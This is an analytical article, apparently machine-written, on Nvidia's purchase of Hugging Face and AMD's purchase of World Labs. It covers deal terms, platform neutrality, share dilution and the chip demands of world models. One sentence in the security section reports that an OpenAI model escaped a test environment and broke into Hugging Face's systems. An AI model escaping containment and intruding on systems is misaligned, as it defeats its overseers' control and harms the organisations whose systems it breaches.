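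Hugging Face also rents out computing power, a business in which Nvidia is already well ahead of other chipmakers. Hugging Face's paid hosting runs on Nvidia GPUs, according to *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026). In 2023 the two companies announced a training service that ran on Nvidia's cloud, and Huang said in NVIDIA's announcement that Nvidia's computing was now "just a click away" for Hugging Face's users. So the site was never equally convenient for every chipmaker, but its independence gave rivals the chance to negotiate similar one-click access.

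### What Nvidia has promised

Huang promised that developers would keep choosing their own models, frameworks, clouds, inference providers and computing platforms, and that Hugging Face would support open models "from every model builder". Delangue told CNBC that it would run as an independent and neutral platform within Nvidia. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks executives' public commitments, condenses the promises to four and records where Nvidia made each.

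| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | Can outsiders check it? | What Nvidia could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face stays an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem | Regulatory filing | Hardly, because "open" has no definition | Almost anything short of closing the site |
| Anyone can upload and download the models and datasets they choose | Regulatory filing | Yes, by recording refusals and removals | Change rankings |
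| Other chipmakers' hardware stays supported | Regulatory filing | Partly, by testing each chip | Support rival chips later or less well |
| Nobody has to use Nvidia computing to build or deploy | Huang's announcement | Yes | Set defaults and routing in its own favour |

Nvidia left the most specific promise, the one about Nvidia computing, out of its filing. Its only support is the word of Huang, who stopped being chief executive on 11 November, according to Inside the Suits. Nvidia did repeat in October that the site would work with other companies' clouds and chips, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). By then the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) also covers the inquiry.

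Nvidia will probably keep this promise, mainly because it would gain little by breaking it. Forcing users onto Nvidia's chips would drive away Google, AMD and everyone who works with them, and most of the remaining users already have Nvidia hardware. Huang told CNBC that an Nvidia-only site would go against "the open ethos".

noze proposes checking that HF_ENDPOINT still works with a mirror, that the interface the libraries use stays the same, and that model cards still accept instructions for any company's accelerators. These are good tests of whether users can still leave, but they would not detect slower support for AMD or a biased routing rule. Detecting those would require logging how many days each major model takes to work properly on each maker's chips, and which providers receive requests that don't name one. The logging would need to start before the deal closes to provide a baseline.

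Governments could also make it hard to keep the promise to every model builder. Nvidia warned investors in its filing that restrictions on models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business, according to Fox Business. The site depends heavily on these models. Developers there have built 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times the total for Meta's, according to baeke.info. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports that Nvidia also told investors about groups lobbying for tighter controls on open-source AI. Hugging Face would face these risks under any owner, since it is already an American company. But under Nvidia, the site's owner would benefit from a ban on, say, models with instructions for Huawei's chips.

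### The arguments for and against the sale

Delangue's case for the deal is mostly about scale. He wants to go from 18 million users to 100 million, and said on a press call that Nvidia would give Hugging Face "more chances to get there faster", according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Free hosting at that scale is expensive. A million downloads of Gemma's weights would come to 60 million gigabytes, which would cost $600,000 even at one cent per gigabyte, and that is for one model whose users mostly pay nothing. Huang has offered Nvidia's engineering and infrastructure to make the site safer and more reliable, and to improve how it evaluates and runs models.

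Security is also part of the case for the sale. Earlier in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue told CNBC that his staff could not use closed models to defend themselves and had to turn to open ones. He treats this as proof that defenders need open models, and it may well be. It is weaker support for selling to Nvidia, because several possible buyers or investors could have provided the money and security engineers that a company needs after a break-in.

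Nvidia has a stronger claim than most companies to care about open models. Hugging Face's own spring report (2026) lists it as the strongest contributor among the big technology companies. It had nearly 4,000 members on the site this year, more than any other organisation, according to NVIDIA's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*. Nvidia has the strongest reason of any buyer to invest in the site, but also the strongest reason to favour its own chips there. Salesforce sells no accelerators, so it would have had no chip to favour, but it would also have had less reason to spend heavily on a free service.

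Critics focus on that conflict. In *It's Official*, Lilly (2026) describes the concern that the platform would come to favour CUDA and Nvidia's hardware. noze argues that users should now separately judge a model's licence, the openness of its code, and the neutrality of the channel that distributes it. Nvidia also builds models, and its Nemotron models compete for attention with those of Google, Alibaba and other developers on a site whose rankings Nvidia would control.

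Delangue himself had argued that the industry needed competition rather than consolidation, on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z at about the time Hugging Face's recurring revenue passed $100 million a year. He might answer that the competition he cares about is between open models and the closed ones of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a richer Hugging Face strengthens the open side. That is a reasonable view of the market for models, but it offers little reassurance about the market for chips, where Nvidia is already dominant.

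AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have the most to lose if Hugging Face's platform favors Nvidia's chips, but all three invested in Hugging Face's last funding round and will receive part of what Nvidia pays.

Whether Nvidia favors itself on Hugging Face depends a lot on how easily users could leave. Morningstar's analysts expect model builders to stay unless it does. Copying Gemma's 60 GB of weights to another site takes minutes on a fast connection, so MindStudio's claim that weights are much harder to move than code seems wrong, or at least badly put. It is harder to move everything around the weights: model cards, the compressed versions that volunteers publish in separate repositories, and the millions of programs that contain Hugging Face's address. A single company can copy what it needs, but a whole community would have to move more or less together, and would probably do so only if Nvidia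 did something blatant. The threat of users leaving therefore protects rival chipmakers well against a ban on their chips, but poorly against a six-week delay in support.

### Use of the site since September

No published figures yet show users or model builders leaving Hugging Face because of the deal. Competitors have tried to attract them. Hippius' *Hugging Face Alternatives* advertised a rival hub in response to the first press reports, before Nvidia had confirmed them. MindStudio says the most frequently mentioned alternative is ModelScope, which Alibaba backs.

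The lack of an exodus is weak evidence that users trust Nvidia, because Nvidia doesn't own the site yet and nothing on it has changed. Some of the most likely responses would also be hard to see from outside. noze recommends that companies keep local copies of the models they depend on, tie their programs to one exact version, and verify the files. A company that follows this advice downloads each model once instead of every time a machine starts, so its downloads would fall sharply even if it didn't plan to leave Hugging Face. Anyone who measures migration after the deal closes should therefore track where developers first publish new models, as well as how often people download old ones.

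## AMD's purchase of World Labs: the terms, and whether it answered Nvidia

AMD announced its purchase of World Labs 25 days after Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Some of the press interpreted it as a response, including TweakTown in *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal is a direct answer* (2026). But AMD had already been an investor in World Labs for some time, and that history matters a good deal to whether this interpretation is right.

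### From investor to owner

AMD was an early backer of World Labs. The Decoder's *Startup founded by 'godmother of AI' aims to give machines true 3D* lists the investment arms of AMD, Intel and Nvidia among the investors in the company's initial $230 million of funding in 2024. AMD says it first invested in World Labs' Series B, which would normally be a later round. Both accounts may be right, because start-ups often announce several early rounds together.

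The 2025 technical partnership later grew to include what AMD calls "go-to-market" work, in which the two companies and their cloud partners promoted the results to customers. In January 2026, Su and Li appeared on stage together at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas. In February, World Labs raised $1 billion, and AMD's venture arm invested again. Writing about that investment in March, AMD said it expected World Labs to expand its computing on AMD's accelerators.

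In July, World Labs itself bought SceniX, a start-up whose software trains robots in realistic virtual worlds, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer's AI start-up World Labs* (2026).

AMD and World Labs signed their merger agreement on Saturday 26 September and announced it on Monday 28 September. AMD's shares were roughly flat in after-hours trading that Monday (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*), about as one would expect, since the price was less than 1% of AMD's market value.

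AMD had told investors it expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approvals. The deal closed on Friday 13 November, 48 days after signing, and AMD announced the closing the following Monday. AMD's largest purchase, of the programmable-chip maker Xilinx, took almost 16 months from announcement to closing, much of it spent waiting for regulators.

### Li's appointment

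Li is a computer scientist at Stanford. About two decades ago she created ImageNet, a huge database of labelled pictures that helped make deep learning possible. She was World Labs' chief executive until the sale. She is now executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD, where she runs the team with two other World Labs leaders, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall.

Li has a post in AMD's senior management as well as a laboratory. She reports directly to Su, not to Vamsi Boppana, the senior vice president who heads AMD's existing AI group. Reporting to Su should make it easier for her to argue for changes to future chips, because she doesn't have to go through the people responsible for the current ones, though AMD may not act on her advice.

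Li said World Labs sold because it needed more computing power and closer contact with hardware designers. Without focused work on hardware, she wrote on X, AI "remains trapped in the digital world". World Labs more likely sold to expand its research than to survive, since it had raised $1 billion only seven months earlier and training models on video takes a lot of computing power.

Li also called Su a great friend and an early investor. Their friendship may have made the deal easier to arrange, and it gave AMD a connection to World Labs that had nothing to do with Nvidia.

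### How the payment worked

AMD paid in newly issued shares. Companies can set the terms of such a deal in two main ways, and the choice determines who loses if the buyer's share price falls before the deal closes.

The buyer can promise a fixed number of shares, as AMD did when it offered about 1.72 of its own shares for each Xilinx share. The offer was worth $35 billion when the companies announced it in October 2020. AMD's share price then rose, and by the closing in February 2022 the same number of shares was worth about $49 billion. Qualcomm's purchase of Modular lost value because Qualcomm's shares fell before the closing.

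With World Labs, AMD fixed the value, at about $8.2 billion, and let the share price determine the number of shares. It used a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) over ten trading days:

VWAP = Σ(pᵢ × vᵢ) / Σvᵢ

Here pᵢ is the price of a trade and vᵢ is the number of shares in it. Suppose 30 million shares change hands at $540 and 10 million at $580. The plain average of the two prices is $560, but the VWAP is $550 because most shares traded at the lower price. Calculating the VWAP over ten days smooths out a sudden jump and makes the result difficult for either side to influence.

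Under this method, AMD's existing shareholders bear the risk of a fall in AMD's share price until the ten days are over, because AMD must issue more shares to reach $8.2 billion if the price drops. After that, the sellers bear the risk.

AMD issued 14,978,322 shares to World Labs' owners, according to Kwon (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, which cites AMD's filing with the US securities regulator. If the whole $8.2 billion went into these shares, the price works out at:

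$8.2 billion / 14,978,322 ≈ $547 per share

As long as the sellers hold their AMD shares, each $10 move in the share price changes the value of what they received by about $150 million.

### What it cost AMD's shareholders

New shares dilute the old ones, because each existing share becomes a slightly smaller part of the company. AMD's results for the second quarter of 2026 allow a reasonable estimate of how much. Verdict gives net income of $2.3 billion and diluted earnings of $1.38 per share. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.67 billion shares. (This "diluted" count includes some shares that AMD may have to issue later, so the number in circulation is a little lower.)

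The World Labs shares therefore increased AMD's share count by about 0.9%, so a 1% stake in AMD before the deal became about 0.991% after it. Meta's warrant alone, which AMD granted in February (Fortune, 2026), could add nearly 11 times as many shares as the purchase did.

Paying in cash would have strained AMD much more, since $8.2 billion is more than ten months of its net income at the second quarter's rate. AMD's share price had also nearly tripled in 2026, which made paying in shares unusually cheap. At the price from the start of the year, AMD would have needed roughly 40 million shares, or about 2.4% of the company, to pay the same amount. *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B* (Lilly, 2026) ranks the purchase as AMD's second-largest ever. The higher share price helps explain why AMD made it in September 2026 and not a year earlier.

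### Was $8.2 billion a high price?

World Labs had about 70 employees, including the robotics experts from SceniX. AMD paid about $117 million for each of them.

| AMD's purchase | Price when announced | Paid in | Former owners' share of AMD | Employees | Price per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx (2020) | $35 billion | Shares | About 26% | About 4,900 | $7 million |
| Silo AI (2024) | $665 million | Cash | None | About 300 | $2.2 million |
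| World Labs (2026) | $8.2 billion | Shares | 0.9% | About 70 | $117 million |

AMD's price for World Labs is more than fifty times as much per employee as it paid for Silo AI, a model laboratory it bought earlier. Most of the difference is probably because the amount of client work Silo AI can do grows roughly in line with its staff, while World Labs' investors were betting that a small team could produce models that very many people would use.

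The figure is also a poor guide to what the employees received, because the money goes to everyone who owned World Labs, including investors who had put in about $1 billion. AMD has not given a breakdown.

The price looks less extreme when compared with World Labs' earlier valuations. Investors valued the company at about $1 billion in 2024, and AMD paid roughly eight times that two years later. Most of the increase came before AMD's offer. In January 2026 World Labs was reportedly discussing a funding round at a valuation of about $5 billion. AMD paid 1.6 times that, close to the multiples for Modular and Hugging Face.

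Even 1.6 may be too high, because the $5 billion valuation may not have included the $1 billion that World Labs raised in February. If it didn't, the company was worth $6 billion after the round, and AMD paid about 1.4 times that. AMD also acquired whatever was left of the $1 billion.

AMD didn't pay an unusual premium by this year's standards. It accepted a very high valuation that venture investors, including AMD, had more or less already settled on. World Labs' revenue wouldn't help much in judging whether that valuation was right, because AMD wanted the company mainly for its research.

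### What the dates can show

The dates suggest that AMD could have agreed to buy World Labs in reaction to Nvidia. Business Insider reported Nvidia's talks with Hugging Face on 24 August, and AMD signed its agreement with World Labs 33 days later. That would be fast for an $8.2 billion purchase but quite possible, and Nvidia and Hugging Face also agreed terms within weeks. AMD already knew the company, because it had worked with World Labs' engineers for a year and had presumably seen its accounts as an investor. The SceniX purchase also fits a late start to the talks, since World Labs was still expanding as an independent company in July.

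The timing is poor evidence that AMD was responding to Nvidia, because AMD buys companies often. CRN Asia's *AMD buys AI startup led by Neuralink veterans in ongoing acquisition spree* describes its purchase of MK1, a maker of inference software, in November 2025. AMD then bought MEXT in June 2026 and Taalas in August, making at least three purchases in the ten months before Nvidia's announcement. If AMD's deals came at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in any given 25-day period would be more than one in five. McCallion (2026) puts the World Labs deal in this series, as the title *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* suggests.

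The size of the deal is harder to attribute to chance, because AMD has made only one larger purchase. But the rise in AMD's share price partly explains the size, and AMD's existing stake in World Labs made it an obvious company to buy.

The two sellers also gave similar reasons for selling. Delangue wanted more resources and scale, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia puts its money where its mouth is on open weight AI* also reports, and World Labs said much the same. Both start-ups needed more than they could easily provide for themselves, and both chipmakers had plenty of money, so they might well have made these deals in the same month even if neither buyer had been watching the other.

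A history of the negotiations could settle whether AMD bought World Labs in response to Nvidia, but AMD didn't have to publish one. US companies normally send shareholders such a history before a merger vote, with the dates of the main meetings and offers. AMD and Xilinx did so before their shareholders voted in 2021. But World Labs was privately owned, and the shares AMD issued came to 0.9% of its existing shares, well below the 20% at which Nasdaq, AMD's stock exchange, generally requires the buyer's shareholders to vote.

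If such a history ever comes out, the most useful detail will be the date of AMD's first offer. If AMD made that offer before 24 August, it could not have been reacting to press reports about Hugging Face, though as an investor in Hugging Face it might have heard of the talks privately. A later offer would be consistent with TweakTown's claim but would not prove it.

### A model laboratory is a strange reply to a distribution platform

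The stronger evidence against the claim is that World Labs does not address what the Hugging Face deal threatens AMD with, which is slower support and less prominent placement for its hardware. World Labs has no site comparable to Hugging Face, and its work on generating three-dimensional scenes does not help a developer who finds that a new language model runs badly on AMD's GPUs.

AMD could have responded more directly by backing a rival hub, paying for a neutral copy of the most popular models, or hiring a large team to keep Transformers working well on ROCm. Any of these would have cost far less than $8.2 billion. None of the purchases AMD announced in 2026 is a distribution platform.

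*AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (Gibson, 2026) also reports AMD's stated aim of learning from World Labs' research, which suggests that the purchase was not a reaction to Nvidia. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chief executive who was reacting to a rival would be unlikely to say so in a press release. AMD's behaviour before September is more convincing. It had invested in World Labs twice and spent a year working with its engineers before anyone outside the companies knew that Hugging Face was for sale.

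World Labs described the aim of the combined company as an open AI ecosystem that spans "hardware, software, platforms, and widely accessible open models". This is close to Nvidia's language about Hugging Face, and it is one hint that the deal was a response to Nvidia. Su also told Bloomberg that AMD would contribute more open and proprietary models. But AMD has presented itself as the open alternative to Nvidia for years. It was already using the phrase "open standards" when it agreed to buy Silo AI in July 2024 (AMD, 2024), more than two years before the World Labs deal.

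### Other readings of the rivalry

Analysts mostly compared the purchase with Nvidia's whole range of products. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) quotes Shrish Pant of Gartner, who argues that AMD "can't win just by selling cheaper chips" because Nvidia won business customers with an entire ecosystem. Pant thinks World Labs makes AMD a supplier of everything from the hardware and compiler to finished models.

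AMD's purchase of World Labs seems to have narrowed Nvidia's lead only "a little", as the summary at the top of Singal's article puts it. World Labs covers one family of models, and most companies that buy accelerators want to run language models, which they get elsewhere. A customer who asked AMD for a full set of products like Nvidia's would still find large gaps.

Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research, whom Singal also quotes, connects the deal to physical AI, the use of AI in robots, vehicles and industrial simulation. Sharma says AMD has to match Nvidia products including Omniverse, for creating simulations; Cosmos, a family of world models; and GR00T and Isaac, for robots. Oreskovic also presents the deal as a way for AMD to compete with Nvidia in physical AI.

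If AMD's purchase of World Labs was a response to Nvidia, it matches Cosmos much more closely than Hugging Face. World Labs and Cosmos are both in the model layer, and both generate simulated environments in which developers could train robots. Nvidia introduced Cosmos in January 2025, and AMD and World Labs began their technical partnership the same year. AMD's dealings with World Labs since 2025 could therefore be a response to Nvidia's work on physical AI, but only those of the last month could be a response to the Hugging Face deal.

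A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times mentions the Hugging Face purchase as a parallel. It says Nvidia pioneered selling equipment and services together with its chips, and now does this to reach customers beyond the big cloud companies. AMD wants to offer data-centre customers a similar range. On this account, both chipmakers are following the same plan, with Nvidia some years ahead, and one purchase need not have caused the other.

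AMD would probably have bought World Labs, or at least tried to, even if Hugging Face had stayed independent. But the Hugging Face deal could have affected when AMD signed and how much it paid. It showed World Labs' owners what a chipmaker would spend on a well-known AI company with little revenue. It may also have made AMD worry that another bidder would buy World Labs first, perhaps Nvidia, which, like AMD, had invested in the company. No public evidence supports either possibility, but both are more plausible than AMD choosing World Labs because Hugging Face was sold.

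## What a chipmaker gains from owning a model laboratory

AMD says it bought World Labs to design better hardware. Su argues that this work "requires a deep understanding of how models are evolving" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B*). The argument is plausible because World Labs' models use a chip quite differently from the language models that most of AMD's big customers run.

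### What goes into the models and what comes out

World Labs opened Marble to the public on 12 November 2025. Marble can build a three-dimensional scene from a text description, pictures, a short video, or a rough layout of boxes and planes, according to World Labs' *Marble* (2025). The user can edit the scene, enlarge it or join it to other scenes. The user can export it as a video, as a mesh (a surface of small triangles, the usual format for games), or as Gaussian splats, which are semi-transparent particles that together look like a solid scene. Ordinary graphics software can draw the splats from any angle, even in a web browser, so the AI model runs only once per scene.

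Atlas, which World Labs announced on 1 September 2026, works mainly from two-dimensional images. Each image comes with a camera pose, meaning the camera's position and direction. The user specifies a new pose, and Atlas predicts the view from it.

Atlas first converts the images into tokens, which represent patches of a picture instead of pieces of words. As its layers process the tokens, it can store intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache, a working memory that language models also use. To make the new view, Atlas starts from random noise and removes some of it in each of several passes, using the stored images as a guide. The finished view can then guide later views. Atlas outputs a picture or a video of up to a minute. It can also estimate the distance to each point and turn the result into splats.

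Atlas has to invent whatever the input doesn't show. In an example from World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model draws an aerial view of a property from one photograph of its garden. It gets the garden right but invents the buildings. Adding a second photograph corrects the cottage, and adding a third corrects the main house.

On 5 November World Labs released Frameboy, a demonstration in which people steer the camera and see new views as they move. It runs a faster variant of Atlas on cloud GPUs and streams up to 15 frames per second to a browser, according to World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026). A week later, one day before AMD completed its purchase, World Labs released Atlas itself, with tools for developers.

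### How Atlas compares with other models

World Labs published two sets of comparisons and ran the competing models itself in both. In one set, outside raters watched pairs of videos and chose the one that better followed an intended camera path. They preferred Atlas 75% of the time against MiniMax H3, 81% against Google's Gemini Omni Flash, 86% against Happy Horse 1.1, 93% against FLUX 3 and 94% against Seedance 2.5.

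Atlas received each camera path as exact coordinates, though, while the other models received descriptions in words because they don't accept coordinates. World Labs acknowledges that better prompts might have helped some of those models. The result is good evidence that coordinates control a camera better than words do. It is little evidence of which model makes better-looking pictures, since the raters weren't judging that.

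The other, more informative comparison gave Atlas and five specialised open-source models photographs with known camera poses and had them locate every visible point in three dimensions. Atlas's average error relative to the true position was 2.5%, against 2.9% for the best of the five. For a wall four metres away, that is an error of roughly 10 centimetres instead of 11 or 12. Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven test sets, though its lead on one of them, the street scenes of KITTI, was negligible (6.00% against 6.02%). On the seventh, Tanks and Temples, one of the specialised models beat it, 4.0% to 4.2%.

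These are strong results for a model that also generates video, and they suggest that AMD bought a team near the front of its field. But the field is narrow, and a team can be very good at world models without knowing what most accelerator buyers will need.

### The time available for one frame

At 15 frames per second, Frameboy has about 67 milliseconds to produce each frame. Other real-time world models have less time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, which leaves 42 milliseconds. GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system* reports that Waypoint 1.5, from the start-up Overworld, reaches 60 frames per second on consumer hardware, which leaves 17 milliseconds. Waypoint has the least time per frame and runs on the weakest chips of the three, so it must do far less computation per frame. Chatbots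 have no comparable deadline, because users don't mind if a word arrives 50 milliseconds late, whereas a late frame makes the picture stutter.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a chip. Assume a world model with 10 billion weights that represents each frame with 1,600 tokens and removes the noise in four passes. These are illustrative figures, not Atlas's real ones. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a frame needs:

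2 × 10 billion × 1,600 × 4 = 128 trillion operations

AMD's MI355X can do at most about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. The table compares this world model with a language model of the same size, each serving one user on that chip.

| | Language model, one token | World model, one frame |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed together | 1 | 1,600 |
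| Passes through the weights | 1 | 4 |
| Arithmetic | 0.02 trillion operations | 128 trillion operations |
| Time for the arithmetic, at peak speed | 0.008 ms | 51 ms |
| Weights read from memory | 20 GB | 80 GB |
| Time to read them | 2.5 ms | 10 ms |

The language model takes about 300 times as long to fetch weights as to calculate with them, so a chip designer who cared only about that model would choose faster memory. The world model takes five times as long to calculate as to fetch, so it would benefit more from additional multipliers.

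Companies that serve language models narrow this gap by processing hundreds of users' requests together, so the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. Sharing fetches this way does little for a world model, because a single user already keeps the multipliers busy and a second user needs nearly a second GPU. This probably helps explain why World Labs admits that Frameboy needs a powerful server and "is not cheap" compared with ordinary graphics.

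The table leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token of the new frame with the tokens it has stored. If the cache holds ten earlier frames and the model has 40 layers, each 5,120 numbers wide, attention adds about 84 trillion operations. The arithmetic then takes 85 milliseconds, so the model misses Frameboy's deadline even at the chip's theoretical top speed. Using 8-bit numbers would double that speed and cut the time to about 42 milliseconds. Running two noise-removing passes instead of four would save about as much. Either change could make the pictures worse, and only someone with the model can measure how much.

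Memory is another limit. In *RTFM* (2025), a post about an earlier real-time model, World Labs estimated that interactive 4K video at 60 frames per second would require over 100,000 tokens per second. To keep the scene consistent for an hour or more, the model would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens. In the illustrative model, with a common method of shrinking the cache, each token takes up about 160 kilobytes. At 100 million tokens, one user's cache would take up about 16 terabytes, which is all the memory of 57 MI355Xs. RTFM avoided this by retrieving only the stored frames near the camera's current position, and it ran on a single GPU.

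World Labs concluded that the straightforward approach was "neither feasible nor economically viable" on existing hardware. This makes Li's reasons for selling easier to understand, since World Labs's product needs chips that nobody yet makes and the company has good reason to want a say in their design.

### Designing a chip years before anyone uses it

Two or three years before a new accelerator goes on sale, its architects collect a sample of the models they expect customers to run and simulate them on several possible designs. Space on the chip is limited, so more multipliers leave less room for fast memory. Perhaps a year before the launch, the company freezes the design and sends it to the manufacturer. After that, it can improve the software and sometimes attach more memory, as AMD did in 2024 with the MI325X, which has the same processor as the MI300X but 256 GB of memory instead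 of 192 GB. But it can't easily change the kinds of arithmetic the chip does.

AMD is now making decisions about chips that it will sell in about 2029, and nobody has trained the models those chips will run. A laboratory can help by sharing models that are still in development and by profiling them, which means recording how long each operation spends calculating and how long it spends waiting for data. It can also train one model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions and compare the results. This test matters particularly for world models because each frame becomes input for later ones, so a rounding error that nobody would see in a single picture might ruin the scene after a thousand frames. The laboratory can also find out how many earlier frames a model needs, which helps determine how much memory the chip should have.

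Google, which designs its TPUs alongside its own models, is the best-documented example. In 2017 its engineers published a breakdown of the first TPU's workload. Simple networks of fully connected layers made up 61% of the demand, networks for sequences such as speech and text made up 29%, and convolutional networks, which recognise images, made up only 5%. Academic chip designers were concentrating on convolutional networks at the time, so an outsider who relied on published research would have designed for the wrong models.

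Google's researchers also influenced the number format its chips use. A 16-bit number divides its bits between range, meaning how large or small a value it can hold, and precision. The researchers found that neural networks need range much more than precision, so Google designed a format called bfloat16 that favors range. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of precision bits, so a bfloat16 multiplier takes up about half the space of one for the older 16-bit format. Rivals can copy an idea like this, but usually not until their next chip. Nvidia and AMD both adopted bfloat16 in chips they launched in 2020, about three years after Google announced its first TPU with the format.

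Google's experience also shows how hard it can be to predict which models a chip will run. Its engineers designed the first TPU before the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models and Atlas, existed. By 2020 one family of transformers, BERT, accounted for more than a quarter of the inference work on Google's TPUs.

The comparison with Google makes AMD's purchase look more useful than it is in one respect. Google knew that convolutional networks were only 5% of the work because it could see what its data centres were running for billions of people. World Labs can show AMD what a new world model needs from a chip, but not how many customers will run one. AMD still has to learn that from its cloud and laboratory customers.

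### Taalas, where the chip is the model

Taalas takes designing chips and models together to its extreme. When AMD announced the purchase in August, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic described the approach as "building the hardware around the model". The model's weights are part of the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory for every token.

In February 2026 Taalas reported that its first chip, the HC1, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. A GPU storing that model with one byte per weight would have to read 8 GB for every token. At the MI355X's memory speed, it could produce at most about 1,000 tokens per second without shortcuts such as speculative decoding, so it would need memory about 17 times as fast to match the HC1.

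The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, although Taalas allows small add-on adjustments to the model. To fit it on the chip, Taalas stored most of the weights in 3 bits and the rest in 6, and acknowledged some loss of quality. Taalas said it could turn a new model into a chip in two months, which is very fast for hardware. But Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the HC1 appeared, and better small models were available for free. The approach suits a company that expects to run one model in huge volumes for a year or more, which few companies can be confident of doing.

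AMD completed the purchase in November and plans to build systems that combine Taalas' technology with its own GPUs, but its August announcement included no speeds or product dates. One natural combination would be speculative decoding, with the small model on a Taalas chip and the large one on a GPU, though AMD hasn't said it plans to do this.

A laboratory inside AMD could make Taalas' approach more practical by choosing early which model to build into the chip and freezing its weights. But World Labs is a slightly odd partner for this, because Taalas' method mainly removes the time a chip spends fetching weights, which is a small part of the total in the illustrative world model above. The method would help much more with language models, which AMD can download without owning a laboratory, just as Taalas used Meta's.

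### Learning from a laboratory without buying it

AMD already had most of what it says it wanted from the purchase. It had worked with World Labs' engineers since 2025, and in March 2026, as an investor in the company, it was planning further "workload optimization" with them. AMD is also collaborating with OpenAI on multiple generations of hardware and software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that his company had given AMD feedback on the MI450's design. OpenAI knows far more than World Labs about what a large share of AMD's future customers will run.

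AMD doesn't need a partner to study published models, because anyone who can run a model can also profile it. Its engineers wrote a guide to running HunyuanWorld-Voyager, a world model from the Chinese company Tencent, on a single MI300X, and the guide shows the model turning one picture of a village into a short video. But by the time a laboratory publishes a model, the next chip's design may already be frozen.

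Smaller chip and model companies have also worked together without merging. *No Game Engine Required* describes Oasis, a world model that imitates the game Minecraft and responds to a player's keystrokes. The model start-up Decart and the chip designer Etched jointly introduced Oasis in 2024.

The main advantage of ownership is probably secrecy. Nvidia was also an investor in World Labs and had joined its February funding round, as Deutscher reports. AMD's engineers would have had good reason to be careful about showing plans for a 2029 chip to a company partly owned by their main competitor. Confidentiality agreements help, but an independent laboratory could still have taken what it learned to its next partner. World Labs' researchers had also been designing for Nvidia's hardware. RTFM ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and World Labs designed the whole system for it.

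Ownership also gives AMD control over how the researchers spend their time. AMD can ask them to train one model in five number formats, which an independent laboratory has little reason to do when one format already works. But AMD will have to limit such requests. World Labs' staff are also to continue their own research, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026), and people who joined to build world models may leave if most of their work becomes testing.

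AMD also risks giving World Labs' needs too much weight. Its architects might add multipliers at the expense of memory speed, producing a chip that suits world models but serves language models poorly. Atlas's design reduces this risk somewhat. It is a transformer, and World Labs says it can use many of the techniques that speed up language models, so some improvements would help both. But world models are changing faster than chips can be designed for them. World Labs went from RTFM to Atlas, a much larger model trained on far more data, in less than a year, while an accelerator takes two or three times as long to develop.

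Better chips alone would have to bring in a lot of extra sales to justify the price. AMD's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with a gross margin of 54%, according to Verdict (2026). At that rate, each 1% increase in sales adds about $250 million a year in gross profit. If World Labs' advice raised AMD's sales by 5%, the purchase would take between six and seven years to pay for itself, and the extra sales could hardly begin before 2028. That period might be shorter because AMD is growing fast. Still, a 5% gain is a lot to expect from advice, especially when AMD could have had much of it as an investor.

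AMD may also hope to sell chips for robots. Deutscher points out that AMD already makes robot processors and that Atlas can turn a few photographs of a factory or warehouse into a virtual copy where developers could train a robot. This could help AMD well before 2028, because it doesn't depend on a new chip design. But developers could train a robot in World Labs' simulations and still use Nvidia's chips in it.

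### Nvidia's in-house world models

Nvidia built its world models with its own researchers. It released the first Cosmos models as open weights for developers of robots and self-driving cars. The researchers reported using 10,000 H100 GPUs over three months. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $43 million, or roughly half a percent of the $8.2 billion AMD paid for World Labs. That leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but even ten times as much would be a small fraction of the price. AMD was paying mainly for a team it didn't have and for the years it would have needed to build one.

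It is hard to judge whether AMD also got better models, because World Labs didn't include Nvidia's Cosmos among the video models in its camera test, and Atlas and Cosmos have somewhat different purposes. Atlas is strongest at showing a place accurately from new angles, while Cosmos is designed mostly to predict how a scene will develop, such as what happens next in front of a moving car.

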